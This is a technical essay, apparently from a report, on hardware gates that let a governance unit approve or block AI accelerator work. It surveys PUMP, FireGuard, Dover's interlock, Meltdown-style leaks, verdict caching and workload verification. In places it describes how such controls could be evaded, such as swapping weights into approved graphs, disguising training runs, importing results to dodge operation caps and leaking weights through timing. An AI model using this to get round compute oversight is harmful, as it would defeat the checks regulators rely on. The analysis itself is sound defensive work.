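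Each version has drawbacks. Circuitry that can block memory accesses slows them slightly even when it lets them through. One alternative leaves ordinary memory traffic alone. It makes the host read a special register, and the hardware delays only that read. This version runs more instructions per interrupt, and the host has to save some of its working state first. In another version, the compiler, the software that turns source code into instructions, inserts a read every *N* instructions to give the hardware regular chances to stall. This adds a small, constant overhead instead of a large, occasional one. On its own, it would be useless against a chip's owner, who could compile programs without the extra reads.

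The patent gives no measurements. Leaving a transfer open is also risky, because other equipment may treat it as a fault. According to AMD's *Host Application Hangs When Accessing Memory* (2026), a locked-up connection is likely to trip the AXI firewall, a protective circuit on some AMD platforms. The driver then kills the application and resets the device. A gate on such a platform would have to return its verdict before the firewall trips.

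### PUMP, which checks every instruction

*Architectural Support for Software-Defined Metadata Processing* (Dhawan, Hriţcu and colleagues, 2015) estimates the overhead of checking every instruction before the processor writes the result, for a design called the Programmable Unit for Metadata Processing (PUMP).

In PUMP, every 64-bit word in memory, the caches and the registers has a tag, which is another 64 bits in the basic version. The program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction, has one too. Software defines what the tags mean, and the hardware doesn't interpret them. A tag can be the address of a longer description stored elsewhere. Ordinary programs cannot change tags directly.

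A rule has this form:

opcode : (*PC*, *CI*, *OP1*, *OP2*, *MR*) ⇒ (*PC*′, *R*)

The opcode is the type of instruction, such as add or store. The five inputs are the tags on the program counter, the instruction, its two operands, and any memory location it uses. If the combination is permitted, the rule gives new tags for the program counter and the result. One simple policy marks each word in memory as code or data. It lets the processor execute only words marked as code and write only to words marked as data, which stops an attacker from running instructions disguised as data.

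PUMP looks up the rule in an extra pipeline stage just before writeback, the stage that stores results. Recently used rules sit in a cache, and if the right one is there, the check adds no delay. If not, PUMP does the following:

1. The hardware saves the opcode and tags in special registers.
2. The processor switches to a protected mode and runs a program called the miss handler.
3. The miss handler applies the policy. If the instruction is permitted, it produces a rule.
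4. The hardware puts the rule in the cache and issues the instruction again, and this time the lookup succeeds.

If the policy forbids the instruction, the handler usually shuts down the program. The cache stores only allowed cases, so an empty cache permits nothing, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. However, PUMP isn't a complete governance gate because the miss handler runs on the processor it is checking. Dover's patent describes a similar design in which a separate policy processor can make the decision.

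Dhawan and colleagues tested PUMP on a simple simulated 1 GHz processor that executes instructions in program order. They recorded the instructions of programs from the standard SPEC CPU2006 benchmarks, skipped the first billion in each program as a warm-up, and replayed the next 500 million through a PUMP simulator. They tested four policies, with the most demanding test enforcing all four at once: the separation of code and data, control-flow integrity, memory safety (a program may use only memory it has been given), and taint tracking, which follows data from untrusted sources.

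The simple version did badly on that test, so the team added four kinds of optimisation. They put more than 300 opcodes into 14 groups, each with its own shared rules. They compressed the tags that travel to and from main memory, and shortened the tags on the chip to 10 or 14 bits. They added two caches that help the miss handler reuse earlier work, which cut the average miss from 800 cycles to 80.

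| Added cost with all four policies | Simple version | Optimised version |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime, average | 50% | 8% |
| Runtime, worst program | About 780% | About 80% |
| Energy, average | About 220% | About 60% |
| Peak power | 76% | 10% |
| Area of on-chip memories | 190% | 110% |

The runtime results are encouraging. After optimisation, all but two programs slowed down by less than 10%. The two exceptions allocate a lot of new memory, which creates new tags that no cached rule covers. But the on-chip memories still take up more than twice their original area, which would be hard to accept on an AI accelerator, where memory close to the processor is already scarce. The simulated processor was also much simpler than a GPU, so the runtime figures don't apply directly to GPUs.

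### Faster processors and later checks

Modern CPUs finish several instructions per cycle and execute them out of order, which makes PUMP's approach harder. In *FireGuard*, Jiang, Ainsworth and Jones (2025) built instruction checking into BOOM, an open-source out-of-order processor that can finish four instructions per cycle. They ran it on reconfigurable chips with a full Linux system.

FireGuard copies information about instructions as they commit, filters out what the current checks don't need, and sends the rest to a group of small processors. With four of these, a shadow stack (a protected list of function return addresses) slowed programs by 2.1% on average. AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors, slowed them by 39%, and detecting the use of freed memory slowed them by 42%. With twelve small processors, the last two slowdowns fell to 6% and 16%.

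These figures look better than they would for a gate, because FireGuard doesn't make the main processor wait for a verdict. The processor stalls only when the queues to the checkers are full. When Jiang and colleagues injected errors, AddressSanitizer typically found them in under 200 nanoseconds, but a few took more than 2,000. At 3.2 GHz and BOOM's average of 1.3 instructions per cycle, the processor would commit roughly 800 instructions in 200 nanoseconds and more than 8,000 in 2,000, all before the error was found. That delay may be acceptable for catching a bug, but to enforce a rule that an operation must never happen, FireGuard would need something else to hold back the results.

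FireGuard makes a good case that its hardware needs little chip area. The version with four small processors adds 25.9% to the area of the BOOM core, which is a small core by commercial standards. For three commercial chips, including Apple's M1 Pro, Jiang and colleagues estimate that the hardware for one type of check would take up less than 1% of the whole chip.

Designers can also give up flexibility. *CVA6-CFI* (2026) builds fixed control-flow checks into a small RISC-V processor and reports 1.0% more area and a slowdown of up to 15.6%. Such a circuit is easier to analyse completely, as Anderson wanted, but changing the rules could require a new chip.

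### The cost of waiting

If a program normally takes time *T*, and it stops *N* times for a wait of length *L*, it takes *T* + *N* × *L* in total. The slowdown is therefore:

slowdown = (*N* × *L*) ÷ *T*

For a processor that checks instructions, the slowdown is *m* × *L* ÷ *c*, where *m* is the share of instructions whose answer is not in the cache, *L* is the number of cycles each miss takes, and *c* is the average number of cycles per instruction without the gate. If 0.1% of instructions miss, each miss takes 100 cycles, and the processor otherwise finishes one instruction per cycle, the slowdown is 0.001 × 100 ÷ 1 = 0.1, or 10%.

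Parisi and colleagues' results fit the formula closely. Their basic version takes an average of 267 cycles per check. Their ud benchmark runs for 1.87 million cycles and contains 2,980 checks, so the formula predicts a slowdown of 2,980 × 267 ÷ 1,870,000, or 43%. They also report 43% with a queue that holds a single record. With a queue of eight, the slowdown disappears because the checks overlap with useful work.

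A queue can hide the delay of each verdict, but the program still can't run faster than the governance unit completes its checks. In a benchmark called mm, there is a new check about once every six cycles of normal running. The 233,000 checks, at 267 cycles each, need about 44 times the program's normal running time, and the program did take about 44 times as long even with the longer queue.

About 60% of the 267 cycles went to handling the interrupt that woke the security processor, rather than to judging the jump. When the security processor instead checked continuously for requests, the average fell to 112 cycles, and a faster internal connection would reduce it to 73. A dedicated governance unit should probably also check continuously, so that no interrupt is needed to wake it.

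The formula underestimates the slowdown in PUMP's worst case, a physics program called GemsFDTD. In the simple version, the program missed once every 200 instructions and waited 800 cycles each time. At one cycle per instruction, the formula gives a 400% slowdown, but the measured slowdown was 780%. The formula counts only the waiting, and tags also caused extra memory traffic.

If a gate at the kernel queue makes each kernel wait for its own verdict, the fractional slowdown is the verdict time divided by the kernel's run time. A verdict that takes 0.1 milliseconds adds 1% to a 10-millisecond kernel. With the same verdict time, a 10-microsecond kernel would take 110 microseconds, eleven times as long.

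Short kernels are common. When a language model on an Nvidia H100 generates text for a single user, each kernel computes for about 10 microseconds, according to *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026). The same kernels take about 200 microseconds on the slower L4, so waiting 0.1 milliseconds for a verdict would add only 50%. As chips get faster, a fixed delay per kernel slows them proportionally more.

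Engineers already work to remove similar delays from ordinary software. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) reports that Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, adds 100 to 300 microseconds to every launch unless the programmer works around it. For sequences below about 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), this delay is longer than the kernel's own running time. A gate that took 100 microseconds to return a verdict would add a delay at the low end of Triton's range.

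### Caching verdicts

If the gate keeps a cache of the kernels the governance unit has allowed, only new ones have to wait. When a fraction *m* of kernels is not in the cache, the average wait per kernel is *m* × 0.1 milliseconds, plus the time to search the cache. To keep the slowdown of 10-microsecond kernels to 1%, the average wait must be at most 0.1 microseconds, so no more than one kernel in a thousand can be missing from the cache. That seems achievable for a model that repeats the same few hundred kernels for every token, but much less so for a researcher who keeps changing the code.

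Caching works only for some rules. PUMP requires its rules to be purely functional, which means the answer depends only on the inputs. "This kernel is on the approved list" meets the requirement as long as the list stays the same, and the gate can empty its cache when the list changes. "This customer has used less than its quota" doesn't, because the thousandth identical kernel may exceed the quota. A gate could still cache the answer to the first rule and check the second with a small counter beside it that decreases with each kernel.

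The cache must also compare everything the verdict depends on. If the rules concern job size but the cache stores only the kernel's code, approval of a small job would let through a huge one with the same code.

### One verdict for many kernels

The governance unit can instead check kernels in batches. A thousand 10-microsecond kernels take 10 milliseconds to run, so waiting 0.1 milliseconds for a single verdict on all of them adds 1% to the running time.

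AI software already groups kernels in a way that suits this. Nvidia's CUDA Graphs feature records a sequence of kernels, then replays it with one launch command. *Foundry* (2026) describes it as a de facto standard for running language models, because generating text involves so many short kernels. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* reports that replaying kernels this way on the H100 cut one step of text generation from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds. One verdict of 0.1 milliseconds per replay would add less than 1% to that step.

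Recorded graphs are also well suited to review by the governance unit. *CoRun* (2026) explains that replay requires the same operations, memory addresses and launch settings as the original recording. Engines record graphs for a limited set of sizes and pad smaller jobs to fit, so a 31-token job runs on a graph recorded for 32 tokens. The governance unit would therefore receive the same few graphs repeatedly and could cache its verdicts on them.

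But the data at those fixed addresses can change. A program could load a different model of the same shape into the same memory and replay the approved graph, so a rule about which model may run would need a separate check on the weights. The gate would also have to treat any edit to a graph as a new request. And engines commonly don't use graphs for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt, because prompts vary too much in length. The prefill kernels would still need their own verdicts.

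Batching also makes verdicts coarser. If one kernel in a graph breaks the rules, the gate has to block all of them, and the user loses the whole step if the block was a mistake. The governance unit must also have the full contents of the batch before any of it starts. This is easy for a recorded graph but impossible for a program that chooses its next kernel based on the last result.

For programs like that, the checks can run alongside the work, and the program waits for the results only at a later point. *HerQules* (Chen, Lim and colleagues, 2021) lets a program keep running while it sends a log of its actions to a separate verifier. The operating system pauses the program only when it makes a system call, a request to the operating system for something like writing a file, and lets it continue once the verifier confirms that no check has failed. Even an attacker who takes over the program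 can't erase log entries it has already sent. The fastest version slowed programs by 14.4% on average.

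## Letting the processor run ahead while its results are held

HerQules makes a program wait only when it calls the operating system. Hardware can apply the same idea to single instructions. The host processor executes each instruction immediately, but its writes to the rest of the machine wait in a queue until a separate unit approves the instruction that produced them. If the unit blocks an instruction, the hardware discards the waiting writes and returns the host to an earlier state. PUMP doesn't need this rollback because it checks each instruction before storing its result. The queue can keep a forbidden result from reaching memory or a network, but it can't prevent the calculation.

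### Dover's interlock

US patent 11,709,680, *Systems and methods for policy execution processing* (2023), describes such a design from Dover Microsystems, which also owns the stalling patent. It uses tags and rules like PUMP's, and has four main parts:

- The application processor is the host. It runs the programs and normally has no access to the tags or rules.
- The tag processing unit checks each finished instruction against a cache of rules.
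- The policy execution processor works out the answer when the cache has no matching rule. It is the governance unit.
- The interlock queue holds the host's writes. It is the gate.

They handle an instruction as follows:

1. The host executes the instruction and sends any write to the interlock queue. It also sends a description of the instruction to the tag processing unit, where it joins an input queue.
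2. The tag processing unit looks for a rule that matches the instruction's tags. If there is none, it interrupts the policy processor, which evaluates the tags and adds a rule to the cache if the instruction is permitted.
3. If the verdict is allow, the tag processing unit updates its shadow copy, a record of the host's registers as they stood after the last allowed instruction.
4. The tag processing unit sends the result's new tag to the interlock queue, which releases the oldest waiting write together with that tag.
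5. If the verdict is block, the host goes back to the state in the shadow copy.

The new tag also marks the write as allowed. A write without the tag stays in the queue, so the design fails closed. The policy processor can restore the host by resetting it and pointing it to code that reloads the saved registers, or the hardware can send a rollback signal.

This works only if the host has no other way to affect the outside. Some processors can drive external pins directly from internal control registers, so the patented design omits or disconnects those registers.

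### Four instructions, one of them refused

Suppose a program is allowed to write to memory address 100 but not to address 200. Register r1 starts at 5, and both addresses contain 0. The program adds 1 to r1, writes r1 to address 100, writes r1 to address 200, and adds 1 to r1 again. Each verdict arrives two steps after the host executes the instruction.

| Step | Host processor | Verdict | Writes in the queue | r1 in the host | r1 in the shadow copy | Address 100 | Address 200 |
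|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds 1 to r1 | None yet | None | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Writes r1 to 100 | None yet | 6 to 100 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Writes r1 to 200 | Instruction 1 allowed | 6 to 100; 6 to 200 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Adds 1 to r1 | Instruction 2 allowed | 6 to 200 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | Returns to the shadow copy | Instruction 3 blocked | None | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The forbidden write never reaches address 200. The rollback also undoes the last addition, which broke no rule, because it came after the blocked instruction. If the host carried on from the restored state, it would run the forbidden write and be blocked again, so software has to decide whether to end the program or skip ahead.

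### What fills the queue

The input queue receives an entry for every instruction, while the interlock queue receives one only for each write. The patent therefore allows a shorter interlock queue, on the grounds that programs seldom write twice in a row.

Both queues fill when checking falls behind, most obviously when the cache lacks a rule and the tag processing unit has to wait for the policy processor. If this wait lasts 80 cycles, the average in the optimised version of PUMP, and the host finishes one instruction per cycle, an input queue with 16 places fills in 16 cycles and the host stalls for the other 64. If the tag processing unit also handles one instruction per cycle, the backlog then shrinks only when the host pauses for another reason, such as waiting for memory.

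Reads can cause further stalls. If the host read an address while a write to it was still in the queue, memory would return the old value, so the interlock holds any read from an address that has a write waiting.

On an AI accelerator, the amount of data is a bigger problem. If all of an H100's 3 terabytes per second of memory traffic were writes and a verdict took 0.1 milliseconds, the queue would have to hold 300 megabytes. A more practical design would probably let a kernel write to a region of memory that nothing else can read, and open the region after an allow verdict. The region would be much like the holding area in Das's proposal.

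### Effects that are hard to undo

Registers are easy to restore, and ordinary memory is safe as long as the write is still held. Devices are harder to handle because a program might write a command to a network card and then read the card's status, usually at a different address. An interlock that compares only addresses would let the read through before the card had received the command, so the designer would have to make reads from a device wait for all earlier writes to it.

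Some reads change the device they read from. For example, reading the next item from an input buffer may remove it, so a rollback would restore the host but lose the item. Milburn and Nepal (2021) call these destructive reads in *Systems And Methods For Post Cache Interlocking*, a Dover patent application. They suggest keeping a copy of the item until the verdict arrives. If the verdict is to block, the interlock can put the item back or supply it to the next instruction that requests it. Another option is to let one destructive read go ahead and stall the next, which limits the loss to one item.

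Memory shared with other processors is even harder to handle. Suppose two processors use a word in memory as a lock, so that only one updates a table at a time. One writes "taken" and starts its update, but the write is still in the queue, so the other reads "free" and starts too. Releasing the write early would prevent this, but if the verdict were then to block, the second processor might already have acted on the forbidden value. The hardware would have to roll back that processor and any others that had used its results. It is safer to make the host wait for a verdict whenever it writes to a lock.

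Processors can also pass data directly between their caches. An interlock between the caches and main memory would miss those transfers, so the designer would need to gate them separately.

### Writes that stay in a cache

Dover's 2023 patent assumes a write-through cache, which passes every write to memory immediately and in program order. Many processors instead have write-back caches, which keep changed data until they need the space. Milburn and Nepal explain that a simple queue does not work with these caches because the host may change a word many times before the cache writes it to memory, if it ever does, and the cache may write words back out of program order. The interlock can then no longer match each write to one instruction.

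Their simpler solution is a scorecard, a list of addresses with unapproved writes. An address is added when the host reports a write and removed when the write is approved. Data leaving the cache has to wait if its address is on the list. Because the data could arrive before the host's report, the interlock can also delay each write for a set time, or until the host has reported a certain number of further instructions. To save space, the scorecard can store only part of each address. Two addresses may then match by accident, but this only causes a needless delay.

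In the more elaborate version, the scorecard also stores the data. Approved data moves to the interlock's own cache, and the interlock ignores all write-backs from the host's cache.

| | Scorecard with addresses only | Scorecard with data and a second cache |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data written to memory | The host's cache | The interlock's cache |
| Chip area and power | Less | More |
| After a block verdict | The last permitted value may be gone, so the program may have to end | The interlock still has the permitted values, so the host can go back and continue |

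With the address-only scorecard, software also has to clear the forbidden data from the host's cache while the interlock discards it. Even the elaborate version can't rewind the host if the shadow copy is incomplete. Milburn and Nepal give the example of Arm's status flags, which record facts that later instructions may use, such as whether the last result was negative.

Ending the program is often acceptable after a real violation. But Milburn and Nepal also consider a missile's processor, which after a block could switch the guidance to "projectile mode" instead of stopping. Rewinding has a more ordinary use in a governance gate, where a false block could otherwise make the user lose progress on a long job.

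### Meltdown

Ordinary processors have run ahead of their own permission checks for decades. With out-of-order execution, a processor starts later instructions while earlier ones wait for data, and discards the results if those later instructions shouldn't have run. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed that discarding the results doesn't always keep them secret.

For speed, operating systems used to include the memory of the kernel, their core, in every program's address space, and relied on the processor to block programs from reading it. According to *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020), vulnerable processors stopped a forbidden read only just before the instruction committed. By then, later instructions could already have used the secret value. The processor discarded their results correctly, so the registers and memory contained no sign of the secret. But those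 instructions had also changed which data was in the cache. Because cached data is faster to read, a program could work out the secret by timing its own reads.

On an Intel desktop processor, Lipp and colleagues read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, with an error rate of 0.02%. Reading kernel memory typically exposed most or all of the machine's physical memory, including other users' data on some cloud servers. The attack failed on the AMD and Arm processors they tried, although these also ran instructions past a forbidden read. Lipp and colleagues thought a faster version might work on them.

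Dover's shadow copy has a similar limit, since it records registers but not timing or everything in the caches. A governance gate that only holds writes could therefore leak whatever the host could read before the verdict. A gate that protects model weights can't ignore such leaks, because copying 100 gigabytes of weights at 503 kilobytes per second would take about 2.3 days, though the speed on an accelerator could be very different. A gate that limits training is less exposed, because discarded calculations are unlikely to add up to a trained model.

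If the rule concerns who may read something, the gate should check permission before the data reaches the processor. If it checks later, it has to hide every trace of the early work, including changes to caches and timing. Holding the writes is enough only when the harm the rule is meant to prevent requires a write.

### Repairs and later leaks

Lipp and colleagues describe Meltdown as a race between fetching the data and checking permission. Making the fetch wait for the check would prevent the attack but slow every memory access. They preferred to give the kernel one half of the address space and programs the other, so that the processor could determine from the address alone whether to refuse the fetch. They expected this to slow the processor only a little.

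Existing chips had to be fixed in software, so operating systems adopted kernel page-table isolation, which removes nearly all kernel memory from a program's address space, leaving almost no kernel data to fetch. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) explains that this slows execution because the processor has to switch to a different map of memory at every system call and switch back afterwards.

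Hardware fixes in later processors did not end the problem. *μRL* (2025) lists Fallout and ZombieLoad as related attacks that worked on processors with fixes for Meltdown. Automated tests described in *DejaVuzz* (2025) found another leak of this type in XiangShan, an open-source processor, caused by a mismatch in the widths of internal wires. Small mistakes like that are easy to make in any new gate and hard to correct after sale. *Janus* (2026) notes that hardware changes take a long time to deploy and do little for existing chips.

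*PerSpectron* (2026) describes two broader kinds of hardware defence. Some designs hide changes to the cache until the instruction commits. Others let an instruction read a secret early but withhold the value from any later instruction that might leak it. Many published defences slow the processor considerably or stop only one variant of the attack.

### Running past a permission change

*SpecMPK* (Adak, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of the speed without relying on a permission too early. It uses memory protection keys, which let a program divide its memory into groups and switch access to each group on or off. On current processors, later memory accesses have to wait until such a switch commits. Adak and colleagues found that this wait added an average of 69.76% to the running time of programs that switch access often, measured on an Intel Cascade Lake processor.

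SpecMPK lets the program run past the switch, but a read can go ahead only if the committed permission and every pending change allow it. Otherwise the read waits until the processor can no longer cancel it. A pending change can therefore block a read immediately but can't allow one until it commits. Writes can go ahead because they don't reach memory until they commit, but a write that fails a similar test can't pass its value to a later read.

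In simulation, programs ran 12.21% faster on average than with the usual waiting. Removing the wait without any protection made them 12.58% faster, so the safety rule gave up only 0.37 percentage points of the gain. Only the few reads that use memory affected by the switch have to wait. The benefit on a real chip is uncertain, because waiting slowed programs much less in the simulator than on the Intel processor. Still, a governance gate could use the same rule, holding back reads that depend on a pending check and letting unrelated work continue.

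In *SCHERI*, Song, Bognar and colleagues (2026) study a stricter problem on CHERI, an architecture that replaces ordinary memory addresses with unforgeable references, each with limits and permissions that the hardware checks. One earlier proposal requires instructions that run ahead to stay within the references their program already has. This keeps the instructions out of other programs' memory, but a program can still leak a secret it is allowed to handle.

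Another proposal, BLACKOUT, marks secret data and stops it from affecting timing. Song and colleagues built working attacks on its prototype. The main weakness was that the program could also reach some secrets in its working memory through an unmarked reference. Their design, SCHERI, treats this memory as secret by default and marks the public values instead, so a missing mark can slow the program but doesn't expose a secret.

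SCHERI provably prevents these leaks in its formal model. The model excludes physical attacks, such as measuring power use or deliberately causing faults, which a governance gate may also have to resist.

### CoreGuard as a product

Dover sells its technology as CoreGuard, a circuit design that chipmakers can license and build next to their own processor. Dover Microsystems (2017) launched it after leaving Draper, a research organisation that kept a minority stake in the company. The chipmaker NXP (2018) announced plans to put CoreGuard in "future platforms". Cadence and Dover Microsystems (2020) announced a version for aerospace and defence, built around a Cadence processor design.

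Dover has since moved further towards military customers. According to Manning's *Jonathan Rosenberg*, a biography of Dover's founder, the pandemic turned the company into a Defense Department business, and Rosenberg later became executive chairman and hired a chief executive from a major defence contractor. A promotional profile from 2026, The Next Web's *The next cybersecurity battleground is inside the processor*, gives Rosenberg's count of Dover's patents as 17. It mentions NXP's 2018 announcement but names no chip on sale that contains CoreGuard.

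According to Dover's own figures in EEJournal's *CPU Security Gets Hardcore*, the typical slowdown is about 1%, with occasional stalls of a cycle or two. EEJournal adds that CoreGuard needs about 250,000 extra logic gates and that customers have to relink their code. If a missing rule took 80 cycles to work out, as in optimised PUMP, and the queue hid none of the delay, a 1% slowdown would allow only one miss in 8,000 instructions. That rate is most plausible for a device that always runs the same program.

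In the design Dover patented, the queue is fixed in hardware, but the rules are software that runs on the policy processor. Rosenberg's claim to The Next Web that hardware can't be manipulated as software can, because "It's all fixed in the hardware," therefore applies to the queue but not to the rules.

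## What the governance unit can judge

A gate at the kernel queue gives the governance unit a kernel's code, the size of the job and the memory addresses of its data. The rules people want to enforce concern other things, such as whether a company is training a model above a licensed size or whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

Suppose two companies use the same kernel to multiply matrices with 8,192 rows and columns. One is training a model to read X-rays, within its licence, and the other is training a prohibited model. Their requests to the governance unit can be identical except for the numbers in the matrices, which mean little on their own. Petrie and colleagues describe training a model, using a finished one and running a scientific simulation in the same general terms, as a chip taking in data, processing it and producing other data. To tell these uses apart, the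 governance unit needs information about where the data came from and how the operations fit together.

Checking compliance with a rule can't show whether the rule addresses the danger, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes.

### Rules from easy to hard

| Rule | What the governance unit must establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | The holder of an approved key signed the request | Keeping the key secret |
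| Approved program | The code matches an entry on a list | The same code can do permitted and prohibited work |
| Operation count | The work behind a model is below a limit | Linking work on many chips, over months, to one model |
| Type of workload | The chip is, for example, training a model rather than using one | Errors and disguises |
| Purpose | What people intend to do with the result | Most of the evidence is not on the chip |

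The governance unit can check the top two rules exactly. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. To recognise an approved program, the unit computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the code changes, and looks it up among the hashes of approved programs. The gate can cache the results of both checks.

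The operations in a single kernel are easy to count. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes about 2*mkn* operations, so each multiplication in the example above takes 2 × 8,192³, or about 1.1 trillion. According to Ansari's hardware survey, Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations. But they were meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest of three metering designs against an adversary.

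Many accelerators work together on a large model, and adding up their totals can count the same work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carries only a running total, A adds B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the true figure is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each interlock keep a separate count for every accelerator that contributed to its data. Each interlock sends its full list with any outgoing data, and the receiver keeps the higher count for each accelerator. A list of a million accelerators takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

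Data from outside the cluster is a weak point, because it could contain the results of an earlier run whose operations are missing from the list. Petrie and Aarne would either require an auditor to vouch for imported data or delay its use. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10²⁷. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a three-month delay would make this take at least 30 months, though ten runs have only nine gaps between them, which makes 27. Either way, the delay slows the developer down a lot but doesn't enforce the cap permanently.

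### Four ways to find out what the work is

Petrie and Aarne describe four approaches to checking a workload. They differ in how much the developer must reveal and whether the result can arrive in time for a gate to use it.

| Approach | Can it answer before the work proceeds? |
|---|---|
| Logging and audit | No |
| Automatic scanning | Partly: code is available beforehand, but patterns of use appear only as the work runs |
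| Declaring the computation in advance | Yes, if its steps don't depend on the data |
| Declaring the computation as it runs | Yes for a single operation; only gradually for the whole workload |
| Restricting users to a checkable framework | Yes |

With logging, the hardware takes snapshots of memory at random times and securely stores their hashes. An auditor later asks for the full snapshots, along with the code and data needed to show how the chip got from one to the next. This can be thorough, but it takes skilled engineers a long time and exposes trade secrets. The logs could instead stay on site, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and be examined only after an incident. Because the audit comes after the computation, a gate can act on the result only by blocking later work.

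Automatic scanning requires nothing extra from the developer. Software looks for signs of prohibited work in power use, memory use, traffic between accelerators and, where available, the kernels. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running on secure local hardware could review these records without passing secrets to anyone. However, if the scan wrongly flags a job, the developer may have to reveal the real work to clear it. Keeping the scanning method secret makes it harder to fool, but rival states are unlikely to accept a secret method in a treaty. Inspectors can also rescan old logs with a better method, which may deter a developer who fears later detection.

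In the third approach, the developer describes the work as a compute graph, a list of operations that records which results feed into which. If the graph is complete before the work starts, the governance unit can check it against the rules and then only has to confirm that the accelerator followed it. This works for a fixed number of steps through an ordinary neural network, but not for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through different parts of the network depending on its content. For such models, the developer can declare each operation as it happens. The governance unit can then check operations one by one, but it may not recognise a prohibited training run until much of the graph exists.

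The fourth approach limits what developers can request by letting them use the accelerator only through a software framework. The framework might require them to state a model's size up front, or it might not offer some operations. This gives the governance unit clear information about a computation early, but developers have to change how they work. Adapting an existing framework such as PyTorch would be easier than writing a new one, but PyTorch's designers did not build it to resist attack, and a flaw could let prohibited computations run.

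Petrie and Aarne recommend putting the most ambitious research into graphs declared as the work runs, and using the other approaches for faster deployment. That makes sense for verification, where a late result is still useful. For a gate that must allow or block the work before it starts, advance declarations and restricted frameworks look better, even though they limit what developers can do.

### Checking a declaration by recomputing parts of it

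A developer could declare one operation and run another. If the accelerator might not follow its instructions, the governance unit can recompute a random part of each result. For example, if the accelerator returns *C* as the product of matrices *A* and *B*, the unit can check one entry of *C* using only one row of *A* and one column of *B*.

If a fraction *f* of the entries is wrong and the unit checks *s* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is:

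1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*

If 1% of the entries in a result matrix are wrong, checking 300 randomly chosen entries finds an error about 95% of the time. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has 67 million entries, so recomputing 300 of them takes less than a thousandth of one percent of the original work. But if only one entry in a million is wrong, 300 checks find an error 0.03% of the time. The unit must also choose the entries after the accelerator has delivered its result, because an accelerator that knew them in advance could compute only those entries correctly.

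Freivalds's algorithm is better than sampling at finding rare errors. The checker picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. In exact arithmetic, each comparison catches an error at least half the time, so twenty repetitions miss it less than once in a million. But the checker has to read all three matrices in full, which takes far more memory traffic than sampling does.

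Petrie and Aarne want a governance unit with about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power, enough to double-check the work of one of its streaming multiprocessors. The check happens after the chip has computed the result, but a gate could still hold the result back until this sample of the work passes.

Rounding makes the comparison harder. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. GPUs add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware and software, so two honest operators can get slightly different results from the same calculation. If the checker tolerates small differences, a dishonest operator can hide changes within them.

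Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this variation is predictable. Repeated runs of language models matched bit for bit when they used the same GPU model, software versions, number format, way of splitting the work across GPUs and batch size (the number of inputs processed together). The exceptions were some kernels for compressed models, in which the order of addition depends on chance timing. Most of the settings are fixed in advance, and batch size, which changes during use, can be recorded as one extra number for each pass through the model. Cankaya also reproduced a full pass through a small language model on an ordinary CPU, so the checker doesn't need an identical GPU. These results make a strict pass-or-fail check realistic for inference, the running of a finished model, but the experiments did not cover training.

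Recomputation shows that declared work took place, but the operator may also have run something undeclared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures, hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the operator can later show that the declared work accounts for that traffic. The proposal explicitly leaves open which workloads should be allowed.

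### The size of the log and the limits of reading code

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator might run 10 kernels per second and that each takes about 1 KB to describe, which comes to 10 KB per second. For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the total is 1 GB per second, or 86 TB a day. For a million, it is 10 GB per second, more than a solid-state drive can write. A governance unit therefore can't keep a copy of the whole graph. The units would have to divide up the analysis or keep only a summary, such as the operation counts.

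The assumption of 10 kernels per second may be far too low. An H100 generating text for one user runs 10-microsecond kernels, so a single chip would produce 100 MB of log per second. Recorded graphs could reduce this to about 85 KB per second, because the log could contain one entry for each 11.78-millisecond replay.

Analysing code in advance also has a theoretical limit. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. A governance unit therefore can't always predict correctly whether arbitrary code will, for example, train a model.

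The theorem still allows many useful checks. It doesn't apply to signatures or hashes, which concern the code itself rather than its behavior. It also doesn't rule out exact answers about programs in restricted languages where every loop has a fixed length, or about records of operations that have already happened. A checker can also block any program it can't decide about, which is safe but blocks some harmless programs. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much the theorem matters for accelerators, which mostly do simple mathematics on large blocks of numbers. The harder problem is probably defining "dangerous training" precisely enough for any procedure to check.

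### How well classifiers recognise training

A classifier can learn from examples when nobody can write down an exact rule. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained one to recognise ML training from once-a-second readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including training runs disguised as other work. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

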